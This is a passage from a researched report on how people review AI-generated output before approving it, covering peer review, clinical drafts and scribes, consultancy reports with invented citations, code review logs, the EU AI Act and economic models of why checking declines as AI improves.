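ICLR's response was milder than ICML's, but its evidence was also weaker. It had only a detector's uncertain result about a practice it allowed, whereas ICML had near-certain proof that a reviewer had broken a specific promise.

### Is a ban on AI a rule about checking?

A reviewer who breaks Policy A may still have read the paper closely and corrected every sentence of a chatbot's draft. ICML's organisers acknowledged this when they wrote that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who never uses a chatbot can skim a paper and write a bad review without breaking the AI policy.

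The survey gives this objection some support. Of the reviewers who used AI under either policy, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. That figure is hard to rely on, because people tend to describe their own work favorably and the survey excluded the reviewers ICML had caught. The reviewers ICML caught had left two randomly chosen phrases in their text, which suggests that many of them edited the model's answer lightly, though a phrase that fits the context is easy to miss.

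Other reasons can justify a ban. Authors may not want a company's chatbot to process their unpublished work, and they may reasonably expect a person to judge it. Those are good reasons to enforce Policy A, but as with newsroom bans, the number of breaches doesn't measure how often people review AI output in name only.

arXiv's penalty and ACL's requirement that authors confirm every source target verification, while most journal policies for authors target disclosure. Among the rules for reviewers, only QIP's explicitly requires people to verify AI analysis. Policy A and the bans at CVPR and ISCA concern whether reviewers use AI. ICLR's newer rules fall between disclosure and verification. They require disclosure, but authors are also asked how they checked AI's work, and reviewers are asked what they thought before using AI.

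None of these venues has measured how carefully people check AI output. NeurIPS may come closer with a 2026 experiment in which reviewers who agree to take part work with or without AI. According to NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, all of the reviewers' prompts and the model's responses will be logged so that researchers can compare the responses with the final reviews. Researchers should be able to tell from the log whether a reviewer copied a false claim from the model, but not whether a reviewer who left the claim out had checked it against the paper.

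## What happens when clinicians must approve AI drafts?

Clinicians now approve two main kinds of AI draft. The first is a reply to a message sent through a patient portal, the website or app where patients contact their clinic. The clinician can send, edit or discard the draft. The second is a visit note, the entry in the medical record that describes a consultation. An "ambient scribe" transcribes the conversation, and a language model then summarises the transcript as a note for the clinician to correct and sign.

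A doctor who signs an AI-drafted visit note has to check it mostly from memory, whereas a lawyer can check a citation against a published decision. Scribe products differ in whether they keep the recording and transcript, according to *For the record*, a review of these tools for dentists and other clinicians (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026). Deleting them protects the patient's privacy, but then nobody can later compare the note with what people said.

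### What the law requires before a clinician signs or sends

Clinicians are responsible for what they sign, whoever or whatever drafted it. NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes also makes a risk assessment a condition of safe use. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards recommended in April 2024 that boards require clinicians to be transparent about their use of AI.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment to review all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also disclose their use of AI to patients. The state can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each deliberate one. These duties are tied to diagnostic use, so they may not cover an AI scribe that only writes up a conversation.

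California's AB 3030, reprinted in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, requires AI-generated messages about a patient's health to include a notice that AI generated them and an explanation of how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" them. The law doesn't cover administrative messages such as appointment reminders.

An earlier version of the bill apparently included a label for reviewed messages, telling patients that AI wrote the message and a human reviewed it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) describes this label, though it also lists the exemption as a recent amendment. The enacted law has no such label, so a patient who receives a reviewed message may never learn that AI drafted it.

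The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a clinician read each message, which probably helps patients more than a notice does. But AB 3030 doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review. A clinic could treat every click on "send" as a review and drop the notice from all its messages. The law firm Sheppard Mullin advises health care organisations to strengthen their oversight so that review does not become a "rubber stamp". It also mentions concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

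Clinics also have a small commercial reason to avoid the notice. In a survey experiment with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee, people preferred AI-drafted replies to doctors' replies, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. The European Union's exemption for reviewed news text creates a similar incentive, although a wrong answer from a clinic can do more direct harm.

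### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether physicians catch errors in draft replies. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI drafts to review and edit in a simulation. Four drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

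- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five noticed the error in a reply about a child.

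Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited messages as checked would have included these messages, even though they still contained the errors.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, an example of automation bias.

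With only 20 participants, the rates are uncertain. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The physicians also weren't answering real patients, and the study didn't measure how often they would have made the same mistakes writing their own replies. A doctor who doesn't think of ketoacidosis while reading a draft might not think of it when writing a reply either. Even so, a detection rate of about one third is low, particularly since the participants had been asked to review the drafts. If these had been real messages in California, the physicians could have said they had read and reviewed them, and the patients would have received no AI notice.

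### Draft replies in real clinics

Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs, which automatically record activity in a medical record system, to follow 75 health care professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% in other live trials. In the trial with the 17.5% rate, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with few or no edits.

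Clinicians may discard many faulty drafts, or use drafts mainly for simple questions, so Biro's result doesn't mean that two thirds of all faulty drafts reach patients. But an unused draft doesn't show that a clinician checked it, because clinicians can ignore drafts without reading them. The logs also don't record whether the replies clinicians sent were correct. How well clinicians check drafts matters more as they use more of them, and use in New York rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the model's instructions.

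Errors in AI drafts can be serious. In one simulation that Hu and colleagues review, GPT-4 replied to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and doctors judged that about 7% of the replies carried a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is an old model, so the rate for current systems may be quite different.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians read the drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, found that access to drafts was associated with more time reading messages, no change in time replying, and longer replies. In New York, drafts cut turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds a message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the system also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, which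 gave staff more to read.

Correcting a draft can easily take 20 seconds. Timothy Burdick, a doctor on a Dartmouth research team, says in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch. A clinician in a hurry therefore saves the most time by sending a plausible draft almost unchanged or deleting it, but catching the errors in plausible drafts requires careful reading.

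### How much do clinicians change in visit notes?

The best-documented figures on editing come from a pilot at UC Davis Health in California. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing data for only 960 individual notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

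The editing data do not show whether the physicians checked the 14.9% of notes they left unedited. The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them. If those drafts were typical, a careful physician would often have had nothing to correct, so all 143 unedited notes could have been both read and sound.

Heavy editing is also weak evidence that clinicians checked the drafts for errors. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in 21 notes, compared with 8.3% in family practice, but they reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated. They may have rewritten accurate notes to suit their specialty, or they may have rated the drafts leniently.

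Sometimes researchers can't tell whether a clinician used the note. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, a study of a European health system, excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Clinicians had probably used some of them unchanged, but could have abandoned others or edited them later in the medical record system, where the researchers had no data.

The UC Davis ratings show why review matters. Physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the same rate applied to all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts had an error this serious. Taylor and colleagues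 assessed drafts rather than signed notes, so it is unclear how many of those errors the physicians removed.

### What clinicians correct, and why

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions for 200 visits with 73 clinicians at UC Irvine's medical centre. They sorted the changes into 713 groups of edited sentences, each of which could involve several kinds of content. Of these groups, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses. Changes to wording or tone were much less common. In one medication edit, a clinician changed a twice-daily dose from "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg".

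These clinicians were clearly reading for content. But the study can't show what share of errors clinicians catch, because the researchers selected only notes that someone had edited and didn't look for errors that the clinicians had left in.

The same team interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Seventeen mentioned keeping the record accurate. Some had found other people's details in a patient's note, such as a spouse's organ transplant. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons, and 26 wanted notes that looked professional or were quicker to read. Several softened diagnoses that the AI had stated too firmly. One complained that when they say "possibly this", the AI "writes it as if it's definitive". Softening the wording can both correct the record and protect the doctor from a lawsuit.

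Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. Clinicians at an emergency department in Melbourne still caught many. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcripts, drafts and final versions of 248 notes. Clinicians added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none. They made 872 separate additions, about 83% of which restored information that was in the transcript but that the AI had left out of the draft. The researchers did not report how many important details were still missing from the final notes.

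The Melbourne study also shows how much the time saved by a scribe depends on how long clinicians spend reading its drafts. Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated that the software saved 7.1 hours of documentation across the 248 notes, assuming that clinicians typed at an average speed and read each draft once. The reading took an estimated 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds a note, so clinicians who skipped it would save 10.2 hours. A hospital that judges a scribe only by time saved would therefore count it as an improvement if clinicians approved drafts without reading them.

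Some clinicians do seem to review AI drafts before approving them. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a network of emergency departments, 164 clinicians wrote notes both with and without AI. They typed less with AI, but their median editing time did not differ significantly (19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without). They may have used the time saved on typing to read the drafts, though the study didn't test whether they found the errors.

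Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that the safety of AI scribes depends on reviewers being competent and doing the review, and that the published evidence covers neither condition. They worry most about trainees, who are still learning what a good note should contain. In one large study they cite, scribes saved clinicians an average of 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, but saved resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) 94 minutes. Residents therefore have more reason than most clinicians to rely on drafts that they have less experience judging.

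### Who corrected the dictated notes?

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but they don't mention who reviewed the notes. The figures match those in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), where most of the improvement came from professional transcriptionists, not doctors.

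Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared it with the note at each stage. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

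| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the remainder by 49%. This comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors. Still, the transcriptionists were trained for the work and did it full-time, while the physicians had to fit it in between patients.

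Some physicians seem to have signed notes without reading them closely, or at all. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank surrounded by question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. The marks are hard to overlook, so these notes are much better evidence that review was in name only than drafts signed without edits are.

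The study is good evidence that review can work, but hospitals can't assume they will get the same result with an ambient scribe. Most scribes send the draft straight to the clinician, without the transcriptionist who removed most of the errors in the study. The errors have also changed. Speech software in 2016 often produced obvious nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5" days. Today's scribes can still make absurd mistakes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes how a Dutch cardiology clinic's scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". But the clinic also caught an error that a hurried reader could easily accept, the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note.

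### When a doctor approves an insurer's denial

Health insurers also use software to recommend decisions that a doctor must approve. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case when they denied claims that the company's software had flagged. Nobody can read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so this average is stronger evidence of nominal review than any count of edits could be. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

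A doctor who carelessly approves an AI scribe's note may harm their own patient and be held responsible for it. An insurer's doctor usually doesn't meet the patient, and a wrongful denial saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals. The insurer therefore has less reason to give its doctors time to disagree with the software.

California has since limited how health plans may use AI. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI may not deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This standard is more demanding than AB 3030's "read and reviewed" because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who approved a batch of denials without opening the patients' records would not meet it.

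## What do companies and public bodies require, and do staff comply?

Companies and public bodies write review rules for their own staff, and outsiders often learn what a rule required only after a failure. The main exception is software teams, which usually log who approved each code change, and anyone can read the logs of public projects.

### Three kinds of internal rule

Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, trains its Australian staff to review all AI output against source materials. It described this training in a letter of 2 September 2025, which Australia's Department of Finance later released. Deloitte's policies require staff to review AI output before using it in a client's report, and to tell the client about their use of AI. Deloitte did not say in the letter who signs for the review or what record they keep.

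In software, a developer usually proposes a change through a pull request, a page where colleagues can read, comment on and approve the new code. Someone then merges the change into the shared code. The approval is the sign-off. The log records the approver's account name and the time, but not how much of the code they read, and the approver doesn't have to write anything. A team can set its software to block a merge until someone approves it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls this an effective gate, as opposed to an advisory review, where the change can go ahead even after a reviewer rejects it.

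Some companies exempt part of their code from human review. At Meta, an automated system called RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). The company wants to free reviewers' attention for riskier changes. A change merged without a human reviewer doesn't necessarily break a rule.

Government rules often make someone responsible for AI in general. The Department of Home Affairs' *AI Transparency Statement* (2025) explains that Australian departments must appoint accountable officials to oversee the government's AI policy and publish a statement on how they use AI. Neither duty requires anyone to check a particular document. In the United States, Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building frameworks for public-sector AI that include human review, according to Spatola.

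### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine the IT system that automates welfare penalties. The department agreed to let Deloitte use an AI tool to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations in their report. Deloitte wrote that its review of the AI output had corrected some errors but missed others.

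If that account is right, staff did the required review but did not catch every error. According to Paoli (2025), the report, dated 4 July 2025, cited research that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Staff had given the AI tool the draft citations and a complete list of sources. If that list was accurate, checking the finished citations against it would have exposed the invented ones.

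A welfare academic noticed the errors, and a journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about them on 22 August. In emails the department released, the journalist pointed out that the report cited a non-existent book on five pages. Another reference had the right author and journal but the wrong title.

Deloitte also acknowledged that its staff had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI. The department had approved the tool for analysing code, but a senior official, Tania Rishniw, wrote that nobody had told the department that AI caused the citation errors. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause. Finance learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

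Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, and its Chief Risk Officer ordered a new review of the whole report. The corrected version of 26 September disclosed the agreed use of AI to analyse code. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte mentioned no similar disclosure for the two publishing tasks, although it had blamed the errors on the use of AI in those tasks. It also announced no change to its review rule.

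The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published more corrections on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The second review had apparently missed some mistakes too, but the department did not say whether AI had caused them.

Deloitte said the errors did not affect its findings. Its Canadian firm took a similar position after a report it wrote for a provincial health department was also found to contain false citations. However, according to Fortune (2025), that report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Checking references matters because a false one can leave a claim without evidence.

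### EY's study and South Africa's policy papers

In May 2026, EY, another large accounting firm, withdrew a Canadian study of fraud in loyalty programmes. Its consultants had used the study to market their cyber security services, BIIA reports. GPTZero, which sells an AI detector, found that 16 of the study's 27 references were hallucinated, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*.

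Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* reports that the study credited two partners and a senior manager. Those credits don't establish that any of the three checked the references. EY told reporters that it was committed to the responsible use of AI and was reviewing why the study had been published. In its reported statements, EY didn't say what review the study should have received, which stage failed or whether its rules had changed. In *The human in the loop*, Hobson (2026) argues that such a commitment means little unless reviewers have the time and authority to delay publication.

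South Africa's government has been more open about what went wrong. Its Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in early 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because the reference list contained fictitious sources. He said this was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). In September he admitted that his department had not checked the bibliography (Whitehead, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, 2026). The new draft has been delayed until March 2027. Cabinet approval added senior sign-offs, but ministers are unlikely to check references, so the department needed to do so before the draft reached them.

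South Africa's Department of Home Affairs found invented references in its own revised white paper. The text never cited them, and the department's first review suggested that someone had generated the reference list and attached it afterwards. The department suspended two officials. It hired one law firm to manage the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT became available. It also promised to add "AI checks and declarations" to its internal approvals. It is the only organisation in these cases whose statements include a plan to change its approval process.

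At both Deloitte and Home Affairs, AI apparently introduced the errors after the main drafting. If a manager approves a document before someone adds or reformats its references, the manager hasn't approved the version the public receives. A review rule should therefore apply to the final version. GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, lets teams cancel an approval automatically when someone later changes the code.

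### Code approvals at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of compliance inside a company. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

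The monthly number of pull requests eventually reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Human review became less common and automated review took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

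Human coverage, the share of changes that a person reviewed, fell from 0.89 to 0.68. The total number of changes roughly tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

Reviewers handled twice as many pull requests but commented on no more of them than before, which suggests that they gave each one less attention. However, a reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong. The apparent decline in attention was not specific to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments.

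The company saw no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss security flaws and problems that take months to appear. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review was a deliberate process change rather than disobedience.

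### Public code projects

Human review is less common in public projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI and 16% had some human participation.

In projects with pull requests from both AI agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the people's, so that 16% doesn't mean that people neglected AI-written code in particular. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell a silent approval from no review.

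Human review of AI-written code has become more common since mid-2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced pull requests in 2,860 public projects. The share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human-written changes. The median time from opening an AI-written change to merging it rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. For human-written changes, it rose from about five hours to eight. These times include waiting, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reading the changes.

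In the average project, the person who had started the AI agent was the only human to examine 40.1% of its merged changes, while one other person examined 4.6%. The person who started the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is approving their own work if the agent is only a tool. A rule that merely requires "a human" to approve AI-written code allows that person to be the only reviewer, so a company that wants someone else to review the code has to require it explicitly.

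Reviewers can become less demanding even as review coverage rises. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

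The AI agents were also improving in 2025, which could justify more approvals and fewer comments. In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found that the same reviewers' comments did not become shorter or less specific. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. The records do not support a general claim that people approve AI code with little scrutiny.

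### What people say and what logs show

Developers' own accounts can differ from what their tools record. Most people in a 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, felt that AI had boosted their work. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that data from the same developers' tools showed a steep rise in the time spent on code review. By May 2026, figures from the software company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, showed review time and bugs per developer growing several times faster than individual output.

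Neither source measures compliance. A developer can feel more productive while following every rule, and review may take longer because people are checking more carefully. If asked directly, staff can't report breaking a rule they don't know about, such as the AI ban that many of ICML's area chairs apparently overlooked. Logs don't depend on staff knowing the rules, but they show whether someone approved an output more reliably than whether they read it.

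### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, lending and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

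These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For other high-risk systems, chiefly those built into regulated products, they start in 2028. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also reports the postponement to 2027 or 2028.

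An AI tool that formats a consultant's footnotes is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to Deloitte's report even if it had been in force. The article mainly covers what a system must allow people to do, and it does not generally require a person to check every output.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gives a reviewer no time to read outputs, or no power to reject them, would struggle to meet that last requirement. The organisation must also keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. These can help investigators reconstruct what the system did, but they won't necessarily show whether the person overseeing it read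 the output.

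## Why do people approve AI output without checking it?

Checking AI output takes time with every output, but skipping the check hurts reviewers only when the output is wrong and somebody holds them responsible. Many people who approve output unread may prefer taking that risk to spending the time.

To compare the two, let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *q* the chance that someone traces a missed error to the reviewer, *F* the penalty and *k* the cost of checking one output. A check spares the reviewer a penalty only if the output is wrong, the check finds the error and someone would otherwise have traced it. A self-interested reviewer therefore checks when

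e × d × q × F > k.

Suppose *d* is 0.8, *q* is 0.25, *F* is $5,000 and *k* is $40. If one output in ten is wrong, a check saves the reviewer an expected $100, so it is worth the $40 it costs. If a better model gets only one in fifty wrong, a check saves an expected $20 and is no longer worth doing. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 4%.

A more reliable model can therefore reduce checking even though the rule and the penalty stay the same. With 1,000 outputs and a 10% error rate, reviewers check everything, find 80 of the 100 errors and miss 20. With a 2% error rate, nobody checks and all 20 errors remain. At 3%, still with no checking, 30 errors would remain, more than with the worse model. In practice, checking would decline gradually as models improved, because reviewers differ in how much they value their time.

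The condition also helps explain partial checks. Suppose looking up whether a cited case exists costs $5 and finds 40% of the errors. At a 2% error rate, this quick check saves $10, so it is worth doing when the full check is not. The lawyer in *Barteca* looked up every case but did not adequately check the quotations, which is what these incentives favour.

Most reviewers also care whether their mistakes hurt someone. If preventing an error is worth *G* to a reviewer, whether or not anyone would have traced it to them, the condition for checking becomes e × d × (qF + G) > k. At a 2% error rate, *G* must exceed $1,250 to justify the check. A doctor approving a drug dose probably cares that much, but a consultant formatting footnotes may not. At one error in a thousand, *G* must exceed $48,750, so even conscientious people may decide their time is better spent elsewhere.

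The organisation often has more to lose than the reviewer. If each error costs it $20,000 and the error rate is 2%, a $40 check prevents an expected loss of $320, but the reviewer still has only $20 at stake.

### Evidence that better AI reduces effort

Economists studied this problem before chatbots became common. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* described a model by Susan Athey and colleagues in which people stay engaged if the AI makes mistakes often enough.

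Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar prediction by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Some recruiters had good AI advice, some had worse advice and some had none. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker AI, as Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration*. They also did not improve with practice, while the recruiters with the weaker AI became better at working with it. These results fit the incentive explanation, but the recruiters may instead have stopped paying attention without considering whether checking was worthwhile.

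Reviewers rarely know the AI's true error rate, so they act on their impression of it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model what happens when that impression is wrong. In their model, people who overrate the AI reduce their effort too much, and over some range a more capable system makes the joint results of human and AI worse. People who underrate it waste effort, but the joint results still improve as the AI does.

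Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that people do make rough judgments of this kind. Participants adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". But a reviewer who has stopped checking finds few errors, so has little reason to start again. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because of how they choose what to check.

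### The contracting paradox

*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, models a firm that wants people to catch an AI's rare errors and must pay them enough to stay vigilant. The pay required rises sharply as the AI improves, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A rational firm may then delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

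Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an employer cannot observe effort and pays according to whether the finished outputs are correct. Suppose the employer pays a bonus *B* for each correct output. A check raises the chance of earning the bonus by e × d, so it is worth doing only if B × e × d exceeds *k*. With the same *d* and *k* as before, *B* must exceed $500 when the error rate is 10% and $2,500 when it is 2%.

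At the lower error rate, 98% of the outputs would be correct without any checking, so the employer would pay the bonus almost every time. It would spend about $2.5 million per 1,000 outputs to catch 16 errors.

Yin and colleagues show that when reviewers' pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to get them to check must grow at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the AI's error rate. The same is true of bonuses based on a random sample of outputs. More complicated schemes may slow the growth, but if a single scheme has to keep working as the AI improves, the required pay still has no upper limit. They propose planting known errors and rewarding people for finding them, so the incentive no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

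These models differ from the simple condition mainly in using pay instead of a penalty. A court or employer can threaten a larger penalty without paying anyone. At a 2% error rate, raising *F* to just over $10,000 would make checking worthwhile again. But the required penalty also grows in proportion to 1/e, and at one error in a thousand it reaches $200,000. That is more than the largest penalty for an American lawyer in Charlotin's database, and few employees could pay it. Yin and colleagues also assume that people know the AI's error rate, and let them choose how much effort to make, while the simple condition treats a check as all or nothing.

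An organisation can reduce the amount of checking if it knows where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, all within a recognisable group of 200. The error rate in that group is 10% rather than 2%, so reviewers have more reason to check it. If they catch 80% of the errors, they would still find 16 of the 20 while checking only those 200 outputs. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people make less effort when the AI is confident, and that the best policy is to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It would not help with an invented quotation that the AI presents as confidently as a real one.

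### Why willing reviewers miss errors

Incentives explain why people skip checks. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), one of several experiments that vary rewards, supports this explanation. But some reviewers who want to check properly still miss errors or never get to them.

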